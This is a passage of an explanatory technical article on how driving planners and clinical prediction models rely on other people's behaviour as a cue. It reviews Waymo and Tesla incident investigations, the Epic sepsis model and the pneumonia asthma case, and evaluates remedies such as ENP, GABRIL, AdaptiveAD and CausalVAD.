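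Shepardson reported for Reuters that the passing vehicles "prompted" the Waymo to send its question. The NTSB says only that the car sent it "once stopped". It gives no times for the individual steps, so the car may have sent the question before all three westbound vehicles had passed.

The record establishes that the human helper gave a wrong answer. The order of events is also slight evidence against simple copying, since the Waymo stayed where it was while four other vehicles passed and moved only after the helper replied. One of those vehicles was travelling in the same direction, in the next lane.

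It remains unclear why the software needed to ask. One possibility is that the passing drivers made it doubt what its cameras showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 90% sure the signals are on. It assumes that drivers pass a bus 5% of the time when the signals are on and 90% of the time when they are off. After one vehicle passes, the probability that the signals are on drops to

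(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 33%.

If the software treats three passing vehicles as independent evidence, the probability drops to about 0.15%. But if the second and third drivers just followed the first, they add no information and the probability should stay at 33%. The NTSB's account doesn't show that Waymo's software works this way, but the example shows how passing traffic could lower the software's estimate even if the software doesn't directly copy other vehicles.

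The helper's mistake also does little to explain the other violations. Waymo blames many of the autumn incidents on the prediction change, and the accounts of the 1 December violation do not mention a remote helper. The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and one on 25 March, which Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). Koopman expects the final NTSB report to take 12 to 24 months.

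### NHTSA reopens the question

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. NHTSA has not determined whether the update failed to remove the original fault or the later incidents had other causes. The agency aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

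Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Austin detects violations with cameras on its buses, so several school months there without a citation would be fairly good evidence of improvement. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, reports depend on someone seeing the car. Waymo's cars also had fewer chances to break the law around school buses after March. The period includes the summer holidays, and in May Waymo paused its service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets, as CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Even a lasting improvement would not show which cue caused the earlier violations, because the company could have fixed several things at once.

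### Dark signals and a hidden child

Other drivers' behaviour can also be a legitimate cue. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic signals. Waymo says in its account on file with the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops. Drivers take turns at a four-way stop, so a car has to watch who arrived first, who is giving way and who has started to move.

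When a traffic signal is out, other vehicles provide much of the information it would have given. A neighbouring car that enters the junction may be blocking cross traffic, which gives our car a chance to cross beside it. But the neighbour may also have failed to notice that the signal is out, so even here our car can't just copy it and still has to check whether the cross traffic has stopped.

The software also has to distinguish a signal that is off from one it has failed to detect. If it mistakes a hidden red light for a signal that is off, the car may stop and then drive through the red light.

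Waymo's cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote helpers and waited for a reply before crossing. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the company reports no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and the helpers fell behind. A small team can serve a large fleet only if requests arrive at different times, but in a power failure many cars send the same request at once.

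It is unclear from the published account how much weight the software gave to other drivers' behaviour. A car that waits for a helper while human drivers take turns around it may be making too little use of their behaviour, or it may have judged the traffic correctly and still had to wait because Waymo required a confirmation.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 resembles the crosswalk example more closely. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran towards her school from behind a double-parked SUV. Shepardson reports Waymo's statement that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. That account includes no nearby car that braked first. Without such a warning, the car could have used other cues, such as the school and the double-parked SUV, to slow down before the girl appeared. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

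### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had trouble with roadworks before 2026. In May 2024, NHTSA opened a broad investigation that covered construction zones and traffic control devices. NHTSA identified 367 incidents, including 109 crashes, and closed the case in July 2025 after two recalls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Regulator Closes Probe Into Waymo Vehicles* (2025). The recalls dealt with a utility pole collision and with barriers such as gates and chains.

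On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused its freeway rides and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a news story reposted by Freedom Bunker, quotes the recall filing. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both.

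A car that doesn't recognise the closure needs better perception. A car that recognises the closure but swerves into it to avoid a slow truck has instead given one cue too much weight relative to another. The quoted wording doesn't make clear which fault occurred in which incident, or whether the "other freeway hazards" were nearby vehicles.

Waymo updated its software and began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then suspended driverless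 freeway service in its other cities too.

Three Waymos in the same closure may have followed one another, or they may have made the same mistake independently because they ran the same software and encountered the same cones. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know when each car entered and whether it could see another Waymo ahead. The published accounts don't include this information.

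In the other incident that the DMV cited, the Waymo would have stopped correctly if it had copied the cars around it. On 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. Video shows a Waymo passing the stopped traffic and trying to get around the patrol cars. It stayed back only after officers blocked it with their cruisers.

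This still doesn't prove that the software ignored the other cars. It may have detected that they had stopped and treated them as obstacles to drive around, as it should with a row of parked vehicles. In that case, the software used the cue but misinterpreted it.

*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes and did not yet have a finished remedy. The other covers junctions where an officer directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to the published account, the car used the right cue, the officer's directions. The difficulty was determining how long those directions remained valid once the officer was out of sight.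 The account doesn't include what the software relied on while the view was blocked.

### Teslas that enter on red

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving software. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

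By 3 December, the number of complaints had risen to 62, as Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for answering its questions by five weeks, to 23 February 2026. Neither report gives an official finding on why the cars entered on red.

Some owners complained that the software failed to recognise signals correctly. They saw the car run the light, which is weak evidence of what the software had recognised. It might have missed the light, read the signal for another lane or set off because nearby traffic did. In simulation, Biswas and colleagues saw a model start on red when the opposing traffic moved, but a real Tesla may have run the light for a different reason.

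The driver also complicates the investigation. Unlike a Waymo robotaxi, a Tesla running this software needs someone behind the wheel who is ready to take over. Tesla says it repeatedly tells drivers this, but many drivers in crashes said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Investigators must therefore determine what the driver did with the pedals and steering wheel before they can attribute an action to the software.

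Because Tesla uses a single network to get from camera images to steering, a log entry of "red light detected" would not show that the car's planned path depended on the light. In the TransFuser experiments, the model's map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path cut across a bend. A Tesla's network could likewise detect a red light and still plan a path that depends on something else.

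### What investigators would need to identify the cue

The NHTSA and NTSB documents on the school buses and the DMV's published reasons for the freeway ban do not include any finding that a car copied surrounding traffic. The closest is Waymo's admission that its software misjudged whether the car was blocking another vehicle. These documents cover only a few cases, and several of the investigations are still open, so such a finding could exist in another file or appear later.

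NHTSA has asked Waymo for much of the evidence that would help explain the school-bus incidents. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, with a synchronised rendering of the path the car planned and the paths it predicted for other road users. Waymo must also provide the software version, the time of any request to a remote helper and a brief explanation of the software's decision. A company that fails to respond properly risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

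These records could test Waymo's explanation of the recall. If a car moved because its software had determined that the car was blocking the bus, the log should show that determination shortly before the car set off. If the determination is missing, the car must have moved for another reason. Even if the log shows the determination, it may not have caused the movement, since the same traffic could have influenced both.

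To identify the cause, investigators would have to replay the event with one element changed. None of the 12 requests in NHTSA's letter asks Waymo to do this, although one would cover such tests if the company had already run them. For the Austin event of 12 January, they could start with these replays:

| Passing vehicles | Helper's answer | What it would mean if the Waymo moved off |
|---|---|---|
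| Removed | "No" | The wrong answer was enough without the other vehicles |
| Kept | "Yes" | Something outweighed the correct answer, perhaps the other vehicles |
| Kept | None | The Waymo did not need an answer to proceed |
| Removed | "Yes" | The cause lies elsewhere, for example in a belief that it was blocking the bus |

If the Waymo moved off in the original version but in none of these altered replays, it probably moved off only because the wrong answer and the passing vehicles occurred together. A separate replay could start earlier and leave out the vehicles that passed before the Waymo sent its question. If the Waymo then sent no question, that would support the Reuters account that the passing vehicles prompted it.

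Investigators would need the raw sensor data and the exact software the car was running that morning. Waymo updates its software regularly, so a replay on the current version could produce a different decision. Investigators would also have to run each replay several times, because a decision close to the threshold may change between runs. Deleting a vehicle from the recording means filling in the part of the street it had hidden, and a poor edit could change the decision. The other drivers in the recording can't react to what the Waymo does in the replay, but this matters little here because the question is only whether the Waymo sets off.

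Investigators would still learn little from one event about how often the software relies on passing traffic. To find out, they would need enough access to the model to make the same edits in many other recorded encounters with school buses, including those where the Waymo waited correctly. NHTSA did ask how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Outsiders may never see the results. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that in a separate NHTSA investigation of Teslas in poor visibility, nearly all 55 documents on the agency's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Koopman argues that the NTSB's work is valuable partly because its recommendations can pass on lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

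## Hospital models that read clinicians' actions

Robotaxi companies don't share most of the records that would show which cue a car relied on. But a hospital that uses a commercial prediction model has both its patients' records and the model's scores, so researchers there can check whether the model detected an illness or only reflected what the staff already suspected.

### An alert that follows the doctor

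Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning system from Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use. The first version, released in 2018, combines weighted items from a patient's record into a risk score between 0 and 100. A high score triggers an alert.

The record also reflects what the staff suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a lactate test to check for poor oxygen supply, intravenous fluids or antibiotics. If the model raises its score after such an order, it will often be right, as will a car that brakes whenever its neighbour does, but the alert then gives the doctor no new information.

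Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 (4.9%) of these stays. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

The researchers evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions. Their main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a random stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

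| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Flagging patients at random would also have been right about 5% of the time, so at Michigan the model was useless in the period when a warning would have helped most.

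The share of the drop due to copying is harder to determine. The researchers used the highest score from each stay, and patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others. A longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score, which inflates the 0.87. The model also had less information of every kind before the first order.

Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before the first order. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model gained from the orders. It may be too low, because nursing scores also reflect human judgement.

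A more direct test would be to delete the orders from the records and recalculate the scores, as researchers did with road users in recorded traffic. Epic could do this easily because the first version of its model is a form of logistic regression, in which each input has its own weight.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 validation in which the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases. According to Kamran and colleagues, the score in that validation often crossed the alert threshold only after a patient had received antibiotics or a lactate test.

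An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published studies on the same model's benefits for patients in other workflows. The model could help patients even if it copies clinicians, because an alert can bring one doctor's suspicion to the whole team's attention. But Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts, but staff may also have started to diagnose milder cases.

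### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a large set of decision trees instead of one weighted sum. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the new version addresses earlier concerns, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to Dutta and colleagues, so it may still pick up some of what clinicians suspect. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

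The new version does much better in outside tests. In 2025, Currey and Tarabichi reported an AUROC of 0.90 in an emergency department, compared with 0.77 for the original. Wong and colleagues then tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across systems, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that its predictions depend on more than those orders.

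Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits, so its scores could not influence the staff. They also report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians acted, but their test had little chance of detecting one. The model was trained on the Sepsis-3 definition, under which they set the onset of sepsis at the first order for a culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary test already excluded almost everything that came after those orders. Accuracy did fall slightly under a definition based on vital signs and organ damage.

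Accuracy under Sepsis-3 also fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. But another measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common in the group tested, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. The group may therefore have included more patients who were already seriously ill and harder to tell apart, so the drop in accuracy isn't clear evidence of copying either.

A deeper problem, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge, is that the sepsis definition covers only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as not having it, so the model's measured performance doesn't drop if it misses that patient too. The driving equivalent would be testing a car only on pedestrians for whom a human driver had braked.

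The new version also needs information that may not be available early on. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores during the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count available, so Wong and colleagues excluded them.

Even a correct early warning may not come before a clinician would act. The new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the onset of Sepsis-3 across the four systems. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians, after reading summaries of eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward, but the survey suggests that the onset usually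 used to measure warnings is late.

False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Staff deal with alerts as they arrive, so the first figure can overstate how useful the model is on the ward.

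### Asthma as a sign of low risk

A model can depend on clinicians' actions even when its input does not include them. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of these models learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

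Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this worked well. According to the talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project suggested another reason: people with asthma may pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

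Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 25% die if they stay at home. The death rate for all pneumonia patients is 11%. Nearly all the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, so the model correctly predicts a risk of about 6% for them. A hospital could safely use this prediction to estimate deaths under its current practice. But if it uses the prediction to decide whom to send home, asthma patients lose the care that kept their risk low, and their risk rises to 25%.

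More records from the same hospitals would only make the 6% figure more precise. The model would need to learn from comparable patients who did not receive the care, and doctors cannot ethically withhold it to collect such data. The records therefore cannot confirm the real risk for asthma patients at home, which remains a medical judgement. Researchers caught the hazard and nobody used the rule on patients, so no harm occurred.

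The researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one of their models consisted of readable rules. A neural network had been much more accurate than logistic regression on one of the datasets, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too and could have corrected that, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective.

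Caruana and colleagues later trained a new kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, using 9,847 patients for training and another 4,352 for testing. The model learned the asthma pattern again and rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it. Predicted risk was also lower for patients without a recorded blood urea test, which measures kidney function. Doctors probably did not order the test for patients who looked healthy, so a missing test reflected their judgement.

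A driving model could make the asthma mistake with a dangerous junction. If human drivers know the junction is dangerous and slow down, the recordings may contain few collisions. A model that estimates risk from collisions alone could then rate the junction as safe and drive through it faster, without the caution that kept collisions rare.

### Recognising the hospital in an X-ray

Human decisions can also affect which patients and images a dataset includes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images. Sorting the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

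A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana score is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. A network trained only on NIH images scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725. Training on both hospitals' images may therefore have improved performance elsewhere too, though much less than one would expect from the score of 0.931.

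Another network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the images contain the cue. To test whether the pneumonia network used it, Zech and colleagues created training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied the rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

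A planner trained in several cities could make a similar mistake. If drivers in one city yield more often, the planner may learn to recognise that city from its road markings and expect other cars to yield. This would improve its score on new recordings from the same cities. Testing it in another city could reveal the mistake, although the planner might also do worse there because the roads are harder.

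### From the ward to the road

A cue that comes from other people's judgement is missing until someone reacts. The Michigan test could be adapted to driving by scoring a model only on the moments before any nearby driver responds to a hazard. A model that brakes for pedestrians in those moments isn't just copying other drivers. If it brakes only after a nearby driver does, engineers still need to check whether it could have seen the pedestrian earlier.

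That check matters because copying is more useful on the road than in the hospital. A sepsis alert based on a doctor's order repeats what she already suspects about the patient. But when a neighbouring driver brakes for a hidden pedestrian, our car could still hit the pedestrian, so it has to brake too.

The time available also differs. Clinicians may have hours to act on a sepsis warning, and they can examine the patient before deciding on treatment. A false alert wastes their time and may lead them to give unnecessary antibiotics. A driving model, by contrast, controls the brakes directly and may have less than a second to act.

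Researchers were able to run the Michigan test because the hospital's records contained the time of every score and order. A similar test of a robotaxi would need the times when the hazard became visible, the nearest driver began to brake and the car's own plan changed. The car's sensors and software can record all three, but outsiders would need the operator to release them.

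## Trials of remedies

A good remedy would let a car treat a nearby car's braking as a warning at a crosswalk but keep it from following that car through a red light. Many of the methods researchers have tried only make a model rely less on a cue in every situation, which could also remove the warning at the crosswalk.

### Marking the cues that count

The most direct approach is to tell the model which cues matter in each situation. Ghosal and colleagues do this with a two-stage method called Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP):

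1. People look at a small share of the training examples and mark the cues that should count in each one.
2. A first model learns to predict these marks, then marks the rest of the data.
3. A second model learns the task itself. The engineers disturb the unmarked cues in its training examples, by adding noise or setting them to zero, and leave the correct answer unchanged. The second model therefore gains nothing by relying on them.
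4. In use, the first model marks the cues in each new situation, the system disturbs the unmarked ones again, and the second model chooses the action.

People mark cues instead of contexts because cues are easier to mark. A driver who sees a crosswalk knows that the next car's braking matters there, but an engineer would struggle to list every type of situation where it matters.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried ENP on Waterbirds, a standard test with pictures of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. In training, the background usually matches the bird. The researchers blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, which made the background useful evidence in those pictures. On the group of pictures where each method did worst, ENP reached 72.8% accuracy with marks on 10% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached 67%, and robust training without labels showing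 which birds were blurred reached 60%. Robust training with those labels for every picture reached 73%, so ENP's advantage over it is that it needs far fewer labels.

Ghosal and colleagues excluded from these results the two groups in which the bird is blurred and the background is wrong, because the correct answer is impossible to identify in such pictures. The equivalent on the road is a nearby car that drives on past a pedestrian hidden from our car. Leaving out such cases is reasonable when comparing methods, but a safety figure would have to include them.

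In the second trial, the model's actions changed what happened next. MountainCar is a simple simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. At any given spot, the right action depends on which way the car is moving. Ghosal and colleagues added heavy noise to the speed reading in part of the valley. In that part, the car's previous action is a useful clue to its direction, while elsewhere it encourages the car to repeat itself. The car loses a point for every step, up to 200, so scores closer to zero are better:

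| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation with the previous action | −194.0 |
| Imitation without the previous action | −170.4 |
| Search for the right inputs, from de Haan and colleagues | −188.3 |
| Exploring situations where the model is uncertain | −195.2 |
| Robust training with every context labelled | −188.3 |
| ENP with marks on 10% of the data | −139.5 |

The search method chooses one set of inputs for the whole drive, and it often dropped the previous action, which the car needed in the noisy part. ENP could keep the previous action in one part of the drive and discard it in another. But the task has only three inputs, and the first model marked them correctly in every validation case, so the trial only shows how well ENP works when it always recognises the context.

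The third trial used the Waymo recordings and the human labels from the deletion study by Roelofs and colleagues. The task was to predict the recording car's path, and each road user counted as one cue. Ghosal and colleagues trained the first model on 20% of the labelled scenes, and it predicted the labels with 84.9% accuracy. They then trained the second model, a version of MultiPath++, while randomly deleting road users that the first model had classified as irrelevant.

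For the test, every road user that the human labellers had left unmarked was deleted. The error (minADE) was 0.774 with ENP, compared with 0.817 for ordinary training. Using the human labels alone, without a first model to extend them to the other scenes, gave 0.801.

The test scenes already had the irrelevant road users removed, so the test never used the first model's marks. The result of 0.774 is therefore for the second model with perfect marks, and the full method might do worse. Ghosal and colleagues also don't report the error on the original scenes, where ignoring an informative neighbour could make a model less accurate.

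### When the first model misjudges the context

An accuracy of 84.9% is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of test examples. Labellers marked only 13% of road users in the Waymo data, so a model that marked nobody would be right about 87% of the time on test data with the same mix. Ghosal and colleagues balanced the first model's training data. If they also balanced its test data, guessing would score about 50%, and 84.9% would be a good result.

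Suppose the first model decides correctly in 85% of cases whether the neighbour's behaviour should count, and that the neighbour brakes in 900 of 1,000 encounters with a hidden pedestrian at a crosswalk. A car that always responds to its neighbour gets 900 warnings, a car with ENP gets 765, and a car that ignores its neighbour gets none. Suppose also that ten of 1,000 neighbours run a red light. The car that always copies runs it ten times, the car with ENP once or twice, and the car that ignores its neighbour never. ENP greatly reduces the copying of violations but loses 135 warnings.

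These mistakes would probably be concentrated in certain places. If the first model fails to recognise crosswalks with worn paint, it will discard the neighbouring car's braking at the same crosswalk every day. The second model can't correct this, because it receives only the disturbed cue. Weakening the cue according to the first model's confidence might help, since very hard braking could then still have an effect.

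The first model can also learn a wrong cue. If labellers often marked braking cars, it might mark every braking car as relevant, including one slowing to turn left. That would bring back the copying the method is meant to prevent.

Labelling more than about 5% of the examples may not help much. The first model's accuracy on the Waymo data rose from 61% with labels on 0.1% of the examples to 83% with 5%, but reached only 84.9% with 20% and 85% with 50%. Disagreement among the labellers may explain part of this limit.

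### Hiding cues during training

Engineers can also hide a cue in some training examples without checking whether it matters in those examples. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did this in 2018 with ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-trained planner from Waymo. ChauffeurNet received the car's past positions, so it could do well in training by continuing the past motion. In half of the examples, they removed the past positions and left only the current one, which forced the planner to base its decisions on the scene. They also had ChauffeurNet drive a real car, but this demonstration did not measure the effect of removing the past positions.

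Newer methods hide other information, such as the car's current speed or whole objects in the image. OREO, an object-hiding method from 2021, sorts parts of the image into groups and removes random groups during training. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) compared OREO with ordinary imitation on 15 Atari games. OREO improved scores by 13.0% on average, and by 11.3% when the screen also showed the player's previous action. The researchers left OREO out of their driving tests because it trained too slowly.

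Hiding random road users has had mixed results. It reduced the error only from 0.817 to 0.815 in the Waymo trial by Ghosal and colleagues. Roelofs and colleagues had more success when they deleted only stationary road users.

Randomly hiding a cue trains a model to drive without it, but doesn't teach the model when the cue is unreliable. At a traffic light, hiding the neighbouring car forces the model to read the signal. Once it can do that reliably, it has less need to copy the car. At the crosswalk, hiding the neighbouring car creates examples in which the human driver brakes for no visible reason. The model may still learn to use the neighbour's braking from the examples that show it, but random hiding doesn't help it learn that this braking matters more at a crosswalk than in the middle of a block.

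### Learning from where drivers look

Drivers tend to look at what matters to them, so their gaze could mark relevant cues without anyone labelling them. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used an eye tracker to record 71 minutes of human driving in the CARLA simulator. For each moment, they made a map that is brightest where the driver was looking. Fainter spots mark where the driver looked just before, because drivers remember things they have looked away from, and just after, because their gaze is likely to land on things that are about to matter.

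The training adds a second penalty to the usual one:

L = L<sub>BC</sub> + λ L<sub>GP</sub>

L<sub>BC</sub> is the ordinary imitation error. L<sub>GP</sub> is the squared difference between the gaze map and a map of activity in the network's last image-processing layer. λ sets the weight of L<sub>GP</sub>. The finished model needs no eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 20 drives for each of ten tasks, chosen from the 44 in the Bench2Drive benchmark because they seemed most likely to produce causal confusion. In closed-loop tests, GABRIL's driving score was higher than that of ordinary imitation by 8.2% on routes from the recordings and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. The 76% figure in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's gain with that of the next best method, the gaze-based one from Biswas and colleagues. Because Banayeeanzade's team trained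 only one driving model per method, some of the difference could be due to chance.

GABRIL improved the average score by 13.0% in ordinary Atari games and by 27.1% in versions with a planted cue, an on-screen display of the previous action. Players have no reason to look at that display, so the gaze map makes the network less likely to rely on it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. A gaze map shows which part of the image matters, but a model can still infer its last action from how that part changes between frames.

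Unlike random hiding, gaze varies with the context. A driver will probably look at a braking neighbouring car at a crosswalk, but at the signal at a junction. A network that learns this pattern could respond to the neighbouring car at the crosswalk and ignore it at the junction. But drivers also notice brake lights without looking directly at them, and GABRIL would train the network to pay less attention to those lights. A driver at a red light may also glance at the next car to check that it is staying in its lane. The gaze map would mark that car as relevant, although its speed should not affect the decision to stop.

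The CARLA trial provides little evidence about this, partly because the camera's view was only 60 degrees wide. With lanes 3.5 metres apart, the camera captures a car in the next lane only if the car is at least about six metres ahead.

### Separating the car's own speed from the scene

Other researchers change the network's design. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that many planners rely on ego status, which includes the car's speed and acceleration, because it enters the network too early. It then influences how the network represents the scene, which makes it easy for the planning stage to continue the current motion and neglect the road.

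Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One represents the scene without ego status and plans from that, and the other uses ego status. A third component combines the two according to the scene. The researchers compared AdaptiveAD with an earlier planner, VAD, by giving both planners false speeds. The open-loop error is the average distance from the human driver's path on nuScenes. The closed-loop score comes from Bench2Drive, where higher is better:

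| Speed given to the planner | VAD, open-loop error | AdaptiveAD, open-loop error | VAD, closed-loop score | AdaptiveAD, closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| One and a half times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| 100 metres a second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.1 | 9.4 |

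AdaptiveAD does better in every row, and Tang, Feng and colleagues conclude that it relies much less on ego status. The closed-loop scores support this only weakly, because AdaptiveAD also starts from a higher score and both planners lose almost 30 points when the speed input is zero. The open-loop result at an unrealistic 100 metres a second is the clearest evidence, with VAD's error rising by 14.3 metres and AdaptiveAD's by 4.6.

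False speeds are also an imperfect test, since even a planner that uses its speed correctly should plan badly when the speed is wrong.

AdaptiveAD does not address copying other cars. The branch without ego status still receives information about nearby cars, and training rewards it for using their behaviour whenever that behaviour predicts what the human driver did.

### Subtracting what the context predicts

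Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, do consider other road users. In their example, most of the braking in the training data happens at junctions. A planner may then learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react too slowly when a car brakes somewhere else. Their remedy is based on a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

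Y is the plan, S is something in the scene, such as a nearby car that is braking, and Z is the context. The "do" means we imagine making the car brake instead of waiting for it to brake. The formula averages the results across contexts, weighting each context by how common it is overall.

A single average misrepresents a cue whose meaning depends on context. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a neighbour's braking meant a 15% chance of a hidden pedestrian at a crosswalk and 0.09% in the middle of a block. If a tenth of all situations are at crosswalks, the average is about 1.6%. A car using this average that slows only when the risk exceeds 2% would never respond to its neighbour's braking, even at a crosswalk.

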